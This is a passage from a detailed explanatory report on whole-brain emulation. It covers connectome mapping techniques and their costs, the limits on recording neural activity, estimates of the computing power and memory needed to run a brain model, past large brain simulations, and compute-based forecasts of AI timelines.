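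The amount of work would still be large. The worm study used 113 animals to test 188 neurons in the head. At the same rate per neuron, a fly brain of 140,000 neurons would take about 84,000 flies, even if a microscope could record the whole brain after every pulse. If all neurons of the same type behaved alike, researchers could test one neuron of each type. The male fly's connectome has about 11,700 types, so they would need about 7,000 flies.

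## Scanning and recording a brain

Most of the worm and fly models started from a connectome that other researchers had spent years making. Copying a larger brain requires the same kind of map, at a price someone will pay, and recordings from living animals to set the values that the map does not provide.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

The steps are much the same for every animal:

1. Researchers kill the animal while pumping chemicals through its blood vessels that lock the tissue's structure in place. They then take out the brain.
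2. They cut it into pieces that fit under a microscope. An electron microscope needs sections some tens of nanometres thick, or a block whose surface can be shaved away. For a light microscope, researchers put thicker slices into a gel that swells and stretches the tissue.
3. They photograph every piece.
4. Software aligns neighbouring images and traces each neuron from one image to the next.
5. People proofread the result. They look for places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces (a split) or joined two neurons into one (a merge).
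6. They annotate the map with whatever the images reveal about cell types, synapses and molecules.

The images must be detailed enough to trace the thinnest axons, which are only about 50 nanometres wide, compared with 200 to 800 for a synapse. Mapping teams therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software had a one in 50,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it would trace the whole axon only about 37% of the time. A lost or damaged tissue section is worse, because it interrupts every axon that crosses it.

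### Preserving a large brain

Preservation is routine in small animals but harder in large ones, because the chemicals have to reach every part of the brain before the tissue decays. The best-known demonstration, on a pig, won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prize for large mammals in 2018. Robert McIntyre, who had developed the method with Gregory Fahy, led the team. They pumped glutaraldehyde, a strong fixative, through the brain's blood vessels, then gradually added antifreeze so that the brain could be stored at about −135 °C without ice forming. Judges examined samples under an electron microscope and found the synapses and fine branches well preserved.

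This is good evidence that the chemistry can work throughout a large brain under ideal conditions. But the team started with an anaesthetised animal whose blood vessels were still open. When a person dies in hospital, circulation usually stops before anyone could begin, and clots and swelling can keep the fixative out of some regions. The judges also looked only at samples, and nobody has traced all the neurons in a large brain preserved this way. The largest human brain sample mapped so far is weak evidence about preservation after death, since surgeons removed it from a living patient during an operation for epilepsy.

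The fixative glutaraldehyde preserves structure very well but can make proteins harder to stain with antibodies, so the best preparation for electron microscopy may be a poor one for identifying molecules. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, laboratories routinely get good results with brain slices about one millimetre thick, but cutting them smoothly becomes harder as brains get bigger.

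### Electrons or light

Researchers have made nearly all synapse-level connectomes with electron microscopes. Some of these microscopes pass electrons through sections of tissue 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Others image the surface of a block of tissue, remove 5 to 20 nanometres with a beam of ions, and image the new surface. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once and can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but changing samples and other interruptions reduce the average to 100 or 200 million.

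Ordinary light microscopes can't separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres sideways or 550 in depth. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. If the gel stretches the tissue by a factor E in every direction, then roughly

effective resolution = microscope's resolution / E

A sixteenfold expansion would improve resolution from 250 nanometres to about 16 sideways, and from 550 to about 34 in depth. In practice, LICONN, a method Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, reached about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. That depth resolution is barely enough for the thinnest axons.

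Volume grows with the cube of the linear expansion. At twentyfold expansion, a mouse brain of half a millilitre would fill four litres, and a human brain of 1.2 litres would fill nearly 10,000 litres. Researchers therefore expand thin slices, typically 50 to 70 micrometres, and have to match up the edges afterwards.

| | Electron microscopy (91 beams) | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
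| Resolution | a few nanometres within an image; depth depends on section thickness | about 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth |
| Average speed | 100–200 million voxels per second | about 17 million voxels per second |
| Tissue per microscope-year | about 3–6 mm³ | about 1.3 mm³ |
| Molecules | very few | selected proteins, in colour |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per advanced instrument | a standard light microscope |

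The gap in speed is smaller when measured by tissue volume than by number of voxels, because LICONN's voxels are more than twice as large as the 10-nanometre cubes assumed for the electron microscope. LICONN's speed depends on the microscope that images the expanded tissue, so faster optics could increase it.

Expansion is clearly better for identifying molecules, which electron microscopes mostly can't do. Tavakoli and colleagues stained proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and another that marks gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glial cell. They also trained a neural network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce the rounds of staining needed in larger volumes. But each stain reveals only the protein it targets, and Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of them.

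X-rays can pass through tissue several millimetres thick without destroying it. An international consortium, SYNAPSE, plans to use them to image a whole human brain and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, a single beamline would take a little over two years. However, the target resolution of 300 nanometres is fine enough to show cells and long-range bundles of axons, but not individual synapses. The project can go this fast largely because a 300-nanometre voxel has the volume of 27,000 ten-nanometre voxels.

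### Automating the proofreading

Proofreading requires far more labour than any other step. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but the local branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex take about 40 hours. Outsourced at $10 an hour, that work costs $400 for a single cell, and customers of a reconstruction service may pay $500 to $1,000.

Google's PATHFINDER, released as a preprint in 2025, automates much of this work. It divides the images into fragments of neurons, then proposes many ways of joining them. A separate network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, evaluates whether each proposed shape looks like a real neuron. A shape with two cell bodies, for example, would look implausible. On electron microscope images of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER cut errors in tracing axons by a factor of about ten and let proofreaders cover up to 84 times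 as much tissue as earlier estimates had assumed. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes how Google researchers have since also used artificial neuron shapes to train the software to classify real ones.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, tries to make neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the living brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination, or barcode. After death, researchers expand the tissue, stain a few of the proteins, photograph them, wash out the stain and repeat. If two fragments on either side of a damaged section have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron.

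With n proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible barcodes. Twenty-five proteins give about 34 million, so thousands of the human brain's 80 billion neurons would have to share each code. Most of these would be too far apart to confuse, but a neuron could be confused with one of its own partners if they share a code. If a neuron connects to 4,000 others and codes are assigned at random, the chance that it shares a code with one of them is about 4,000 / 34 million, or 0.012%. Among 80 billion neurons, that makes roughly ten million cases, close to the figure in the 2025 report. The shapes and positions of the cells could resolve many of them.

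*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of E11's version, PRISM, on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, using 23 channels for barcode proteins and synaptic markers. Combining barcodes with shape made automatic tracing eight times more accurate, and the software could reconnect branches across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the method needs only simple light microscopes.

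The improvement in accuracy applies only to neurons that received the genes. According to the 2025 report, a leading virus that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. The proteins also spread unevenly, so the far end of an axon may seem to have a different code from the cell body. Only living cells can make the proteins, so a human donor would have to receive the viruses throughout the brain before dying, whereas PATHFINDER can work on tissue from any well-preserved brain.

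### What researchers have mapped

| Animal | Synapse-level maps | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | about ten individuals | complete for several |
| Fruit fly | a female brain; a male brain and nerve cord | complete |
| Zebrafish larva | several whole brains imaged | still under way in late 2025 |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about 1,700 of some 100,000 neurons |
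| Human | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, under a millionth of the brain | 104 of about 16,000 cells |

The mouse sample contains about 523 million synapses and the human one about 150 million, nearly all identified by software. "Mapped" means something different in the last two rows than in the first two, because most of the reconstructed neurons in the mouse and human samples still contain uncorrected errors, while modellers can use the fly connectome as it stands. Both samples are also too small to contain complete neurons with long axons, which extend past the edges.

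Researchers spent 15 years on the first worm connectome, tracing neurons by hand on printed images with coloured pens. It cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. That is about a 165-fold drop in four decades, though the two animals' neurons differ greatly in size. Mouse neurons are much larger than a fish larva's, so the $100 figure doesn't carry over to mice.

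### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate of the cost and time needed to map a whole mouse brain. Schons reports that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years. A similar breakdown by E11 Bio (2024) adds $400 million a year for two years of aligning and tracing the images. With that included, proofreading makes up 86–95% of the total cost.

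Wellcome's proofreading estimate works out to $100 to $300 per neuron for 70 million neurons. This is lower than the $400 for a large cortical neuron, which is reasonable because many neurons are smaller and simpler. The 2025 report also gives a much lower figure, "upwards of $1 billion", for proofreading the whole brain. The estimates vary this much mainly because they depend on how much of the work software is expected to take over.

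In 2026 Schons argued that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER had opened a path to a full mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron in total. Later in the essay, he estimated that the first mouse connectome would cost "the low hundreds of millions" of dollars and those after it tens of millions, assuming that proofreading will be "basically automated" in the coming years.

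If PATHFINDER cut Wellcome's $7–21 billion by a factor of 84, the remaining $83–250 million would still use up most or all of a $100 million budget, leaving little or nothing for microscopes. Schons also reports that the tool can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that is the pace of one person using it, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. The lower price therefore requires PATHFINDER's best result to hold across the whole brain, and probably some further automation.

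It also requires savings that nobody has yet shown together. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain was on electron microscope images, while the cheaper imaging would come from expansion microscopy. Tavakoli and colleagues traced neurons in expanded tissue with comparable accuracy using software designed for electron microscopy, which is some reason to think PATHFINDER could transfer too. Barcodes might make up any shortfall, but only once viruses can deliver them to nearly every neuron.

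Google's own researchers are more cautious. Januszewski, who led the work on PATHFINDER, wrote with Rieger in April 2026 that reconstructing entire mammalian brains "remains far out of reach". This doesn't directly contradict Schons, because a reconstruction that is out of reach today could be affordable after five years of well-funded work. But no existing pipeline could map a mouse brain for $100 million, so that figure is best read as a target for a successful engineering programme.

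Public funders have planned for a slower pace. BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023, aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. That is about 17 cubic millimetres, which would still be far more than the largest mouse sample so far. The programme also aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

### From mouse to human

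A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, and at a fixed resolution the imaging work grows in proportion. LICONN imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. A microscope running all year would therefore cover

0.001 mm³ × 8,760 / 6.5 ≈ 1.3 mm³

A mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years at this rate, so 74 microscopes could scan one in five years. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

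Faster optics could shorten the imaging considerably. Some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue and photograph it all at once, already record voxels about 56 times faster than the LICONN setup, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. These microscopes cost roughly $200,000 each, so buying enough to finish in one year would cost about $3 billion. Each further round of imaging for more proteins would add time, and a full set of barcodes would need several rounds.

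Imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years, even at 200 million voxels per second. If each microscope lasted four years, the project would use up almost 48,000 of them. At $0.5–10 million each, plus about as much again for maintenance, they would cost between $48 billion and $950 billion. Schons's estimate for a first human connectome, about $100 billion, falls within that range, although he reached it by multiplying his estimate for a mouse by 1,000. To bring the total down to $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

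Proofreading a human connectome by hand would be impossible. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full-time for a year. This is an underestimate, because the sample is only 170 micrometres thick and most of its neurons are cut off at the edges. A human connectome therefore requires almost complete automation, though some manual work would still be feasible for a mouse connectome.

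Storage is a smaller problem than it first appears. The 2025 report estimates that a scan at 10 nanometres, with two bytes per voxel, would need about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes) for a human. The human figure is more than a tenth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025, about 16 zettabytes. But data grows with the cube of resolution, so 25-nanometre voxels would reduce the human figure almost sixteenfold, to 128–180 exabytes. Compression could instead shrink the 10-nanometre scan by up to 128 times, to about 16–22 exabytes, and in tests this did not spoil the later tracing. A team could also discard some raw images after extracting the wiring, but it would first have to be sure which details mattered.

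### Why activity is harder to record than structure

A preserved brain doesn't change while researchers image it, so they can divide it among a thousand microscopes, rescan a bad section (if the method has not destroyed it) and take ten years to finish. They have to record activity in a living brain as it happens, with all the instruments working on the same brain at once. Adding microscopes therefore speeds up the mapping of a connectome much more reliably than it increases the number of neurons researchers can record together.

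No one has yet recorded at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution. The best worm recordings cover about half the neurons in an immobilised animal, and under a third in one that can move freely, because its head swings quickly and its body bends in ways that tracking software can't follow. Coverage is higher in larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain, even though they have far more neurons than worms. In mice, microscopes have recorded about one million neurons in the cortex, just over 1% of the animal's total.

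Coverage figures also don't measure recording speed. Most of these recordings use calcium sensors, proteins that glow when a neuron is active, and typically capture one to 30 images per second, a rate at which many spikes blur together. Voltage sensors can follow single spikes and have now been used on tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae, but only for short periods. Chemical signals are even harder to record, because researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and neuropeptides that brains use.

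Schons considers 200 measurements per neuron per second a reasonable target. For the mouse's 70 million neurons, this comes to 14 billion measurements per second. Recording one million neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements per second, 700 times too few. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, reaching the target would take about 40 years for the mouse brain and more than 80 for the human brain, which needs 17 trillion measurements per second.

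Physical limits may stop the trend before then. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can see individual neurons only near the surface unless surgeons remove tissue or insert lenses. Optical recording also usually requires genetically modifying the neurons, which is a further obstacle in people. Electrodes can reach deeper and detect single spikes, but each one damages the tissue it passes through. In human patients undergoing brain surgery, one thin silicon probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. At 100 neurons per probe, recording every neuron in a human brain would take 860 million probes. The 2025 report therefore describes recording the whole human brain neuron by neuron as infeasible with current or near-future technology.

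For large brains, modellers will probably have to infer most of the missing activity from structure and molecules. The 2025 report proposes learning to do this in small animals, where researchers can record activity, stimulate individual neurons and then map the same brain. The zebrafish project behind ZAPBench is the most advanced example and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored", and thinks that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs. A rule learned in fish might fail in mice, whose neurons have different shapes and receptors. Researchers could test it on the one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex for which they have both recordings and wiring, but they would have no data to test it on for most of the mouse brain.

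## How much computing power a brain model needs

Someone with a complete scan of a brain would still need a computer able to run the model. The published estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected in 2008 ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. Much of this spread arises because some people estimated what it would take to copy the brain's workings, and others what it would take to do the brain's job by any method.

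### Counting synapses and scaling up the retina

Bostrom obtained his upper estimate by counting the signals that cross synapses:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second, counting each bit of a signal as one operation. He considered tracking time to the nearest millisecond instead of the nearest ten milliseconds, which would have raised the total tenfold. He decided against it because he thought his other numbers were, if anything, too high.

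Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points in an image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection:

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

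The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that and got 10¹⁴. The choice of multiplier matters. When he scaled up by the number of neurons in the 1980s, he got 10¹³.

The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand because Bostrom counted the activity of every synapse, while Moravec estimated the computing power an efficient program would need to get the same result. Moravec's figure leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate one, so his estimate depends on shortcuts for whole groups of neurons.

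To use such shortcuts, researchers would need to know what each group does. Bostrom pointed out that they might learn to replace the groups only by first building a whole brain, in which case the savings would come too late to help produce human-level AI. The lower estimate therefore suits a brain-inspired machine better than a copied brain.

### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the requirements for each level of detail instead of choosing one figure. These are some of their results for a human brain running in real time.

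| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10⁸ groups, 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrical compartments | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Small molecules in the cell | 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ variables | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
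| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The spiking-network row seems to contain an error. At 10 operations for each of 10¹⁵ connections, 1,000 times a second, the total is 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. The choice of level matters far more than this error, which would shift a forecast by only a few years if computing power grows tenfold in that time. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study predicting that heat would limit large parallel computers to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s once existing trends ran out. If an emulation had to include the chemistry of every compartment, ordinary computers might never run it in real time.

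Simulating the body and its surroundings would add almost nothing to the computing power needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a complete set of muscles and several times that for a convincing virtual environment.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked a looser question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving): how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software? The software would not have to work as a brain does. He compared the problem to planning a bridge by studying an existing one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

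The method Joseph Carlsmith trusted most starts from synapses, as he explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought the average neuron probably fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per arrival, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He allowed about as much again for working out whether each neuron fires, and thought that learning would plausibly fit within the same range.

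The lower firing rate removes most of the gap between the two classic estimates. With 0.1 to 1 signals per second instead of 100, Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, at most 25 times Moravec's figure.

Carlsmith also tried three other methods:

- **Scaling up from a part of the brain.** Moravec's retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons or something else. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, for instance. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output in more detail suggest 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. A similar calculation from image-recognition networks and the visual cortex gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, using percentages that he called "very made-up".
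- **Physical limits.** Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict ceiling on what the brain does, because the brain may not work by operations of that kind.
- **Communication.** Comparing the signals sent within a brain with those sent within supercomputers suggested 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, although he had not checked this estimate closely.

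Joe Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 report that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that this needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Beniaguev and colleagues trained deep networks to imitate one cortical neuron. If every neuron in the brain required such a network, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s, but their experiment did not show that every neuron does.

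### A current engineering estimate

For an emulation, the model has to include the brain's own mechanisms, so Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is too low a target. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). One can reproduce their figure with a model in which each neuron has five compartments and each synapse has the short-term changes in strength that Tsodyks and Markram described. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond:

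| Part of the model | Number | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁴ | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.45 × 10⁶ | 0.03 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | | | about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses account for 98% of the computation. The total is about 1/700 of the 10²² that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for compartment models, mainly because they assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron. The newer estimate assumes that a handful per neuron is enough, which nobody has tested in a whole mammalian brain. The estimate also leaves out long-term learning.

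The web edition's mouse figures of 5–10 petaFLOP/s (5–10 × 10¹⁵) and 1–2 terabytes need correcting. Its own figures for synapse density and brain volume imply 210–230 billion synapses, which would need 17–18 petaFLOP/s and 3.4–3.7 terabytes at 80,000 FLOP/s and 16 bytes per synapse. The published speed and memory would both fit a brain with 60–125 billion synapses, so the mismatch probably comes from the number of synapses assumed, not the computation or memory assumed for each one. The web edition also gives half the preprint's figure for the size of a mouse scan, which would fit one byte per voxel instead of two.

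### Why memory becomes the limit

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 67 teraFLOP/s (6.7 × 10¹³) in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing one figure by the other gives the number of chips for one human brain in real time:

1.4 × 10¹⁹ / 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 209,000

The same chip is about fifteen times faster when it multiplies large blocks of numbers at lower precision, which is most of the work in a language model. Advertised speeds for AI clusters usually refer to this kind of work. A brain model benefits much less, because each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the other 86 billion, so the calculations rarely form large blocks.

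Even 209,000 chips would not be enough if the program updated every synapse at every step. It would have to fetch 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, which is 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so this would take roughly nine million chips, most of which would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

Fortunately, nearly all those updates are unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its outgoing synapses is idle for 9,999 of the 10,000 steps. Between spikes, a quantity such as the remaining effect of the last signal simply decays:

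s(t + Δt) = s(t) × exp(−Δt/τ)

An event-driven program calculates the whole decay at once when the next spike arrives. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so at one spike per second the synapses need about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, some 800 times fewer than before. The neurons' voltages still need regular updates, which keeps the total near 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. About 5,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic.

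But they could not hold the model, because a synapse takes up memory even when it is inactive. At 16 bytes each, the synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing them takes about 34,000 chips. Modeling long-term learning would require extra variables and so more memory, while storing numbers less precisely would require less. A reasonable estimate is about 40,000 chips for a model that keeps every synapse, and 10,000 for one that drops most of the weak synapses and fits into about one petabyte. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still behave properly without those synapses. Newer chips have several times as much memory, so fewer would be needed.

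Bostrom expected processing speed to be the bottleneck. In 1998, he estimated that each synapse handled 100 signals a second and stored about one byte. Current models use roughly one signal a second and 16 bytes or more per synapse, which makes memory the bottleneck instead.

The connections between chips are the other main limit, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. With 20,000 chips, each would hold about 4.3 million neurons. If each neuron fired once per second, about 430 neurons per chip would fire in each 0.1-millisecond step, and each would signal to about 2,000 synapses, many of them on other chips. Programmers can send these signals in batches, because a spike takes time to travel along a real axon and the simulated spike doesn't have to arrive any sooner. But if one chip falls behind, the others have to wait. Adding chips gives the model more memory and computing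 power but makes communication between them harder to manage.

Existing computers are close to powerful enough. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that was the world's fastest at the end of 2025, reached about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark and has over 5 petabytes of memory. That is about an eighth of the speed needed to update every synapse at every step, but several times what an event-driven model needs in theory. Colossus, a cluster in Memphis belonging to the AI company xAI, had about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation or newer by mid-2025, and companies have since built larger clusters. An emulation project with a good enough scan and model could probably find a powerful enough computer, though it would have to outbid AI developers for it.

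### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Several teams have run very large brain models. The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 and aimed to finish its planned cortical column within two to three years. In 2009 he told a TED conference that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2015 his team published the project's main result, a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 detailed neurons and 37 million synapses.

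Without a connectome for this tissue, the team reconstructed the shapes of about a thousand real neurons, packed copies of them into a virtual block, and used a program to place synapses where branches came close together. The program then removed most of these contacts to match known averages. Around 2012, Blue Brain's simulations ran a few hundred times slower than real time. The 2015 model reproduced several laboratory findings that the team had not used to build it, which is better evidence than matching data it was fitted to. But Bostrom had hoped that success would give "hard evidence" of an upper limit on the computing power needed for human intelligence. The model could not provide that evidence, because a small block of cortex with no body and no task does nothing that can be compared with thinking.

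Markram also led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union selected in 2013 as a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about one billion euros. Simulating the whole human brain was its most publicised goal. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and some threatened to boycott it. After a review, the project replaced its leadership and concentrated on shared tools for neuroscience. It ended in 2023, after spending about 600 million euros, without having simulated a human brain. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and a digital research platform called EBRAINS.

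Markram's teams promised a simulated human brain before anyone had a fruit fly connectome, so they lacked the measurements to build one on any computer. Their failure to deliver it shows that an expensive computer and a confident schedule don't make up for missing measurements, but not that emulation is impossible.

### Simulations at the scale of a brain

Researchers could simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains long before they could model a brain accurately. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion simple neurons with nearly 10¹⁵ synapses on a cluster of 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second of activity. Carlsmith notes that storing the connection strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich did not have, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step. A program could not regenerate a real brain's wiring this way, because no short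 formula would produce it.

In 2013 a Japanese and German team, including researchers from the Jülich research centre, used the K computer in Kobe to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion randomly generated connections. One second of simulated activity took 40 minutes to compute. In late 2025 the Jülich group reported that its software could scale to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex, on JUPITER, Europe's first computer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The wiring again came from statistical rules, so the result is evidence only about the capacity of the software and the machine.

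A team at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by Jianfeng Feng, published a model with 86 billion neurons in 2024. It used 14,012 graphics chips and ran up to about 120 times slower than real time. The team took the broad pattern of connections between regions from brain scans of living people and used a program to generate the individual synapses. The model had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, compared with roughly 2,000 in the engineering estimate above. The team adjusted the model until its activity resembled blood-flow signals from scans. Each point in such a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, so many different networks could produce the same signals.

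The most detailed of the large runs simulated a mouse's cortex. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs some 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Each neuron had a branching shape divided into many compartments, and the simulation ran about 30 times slower than real time. The team took cell types and the density of connections between areas from measurements, but generated the individual connections because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex.

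| Simulation | Neurons | Individual connections | Slower than real time by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion, simple | generated | about 4 million times |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion, simple | generated | 2,400 times |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion, simple | generated, following scans of regions | up to about 120 times |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | generated, following measured averages | about 30 times |

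Despite the improvement in speed, none of these models is an emulation as the field defines it, because each lacks a synapse-level connectome. The 2024 fruit fly model has a measured connectome and is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Researchers currently have computers that can run models of larger brains, but no accurate wiring diagrams of those brains.

### What matching the brain would prove

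If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, computers passed the brain in processing speed some time ago. A single H100 performs about that many operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use. This would remove only one possible reason for thinking that human-level AI is out of reach. The chip also has only 80 gigabytes of memory, far below the 100 terabytes Moravec estimated for the brain at one byte per synapse.

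The software remains the larger problem, because knowing that a computer is fast enough to run a human-level program does not help anyone write one, and studying the brain may not reveal how. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' usual methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods did not uncover how it processes information. Better recordings of the brain might also fail to show how the brain does so.

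Another way to get the software is machine learning, which trains a network until it performs well, but training takes far more computing power than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A forecast based only on the power needed to run a brain therefore omits training, which may require the most computing power.

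### The brain as a yardstick for training

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the computation needed for training in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. She assumed that such a system would need roughly as much computing power to run as a brain does, give or take a few factors of ten. She then used several comparisons to estimate how much computation training it would take.

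The simplest comparison is with one human life. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain that learns for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) performs 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme is evolution. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Between these, she placed several estimates based on how neural networks learn:

training operations = FLOP/s to run × seconds per example × number of examples

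The number of examples grows with the size of the network. The number of seconds per example depends on how long the system must act before its results show whether it did well. Suppose a network runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples. With one second per example, training takes 10²⁹ operations. If each example is a project lasting 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, training takes 10³⁵. Cotra gave each comparison some weight, added forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

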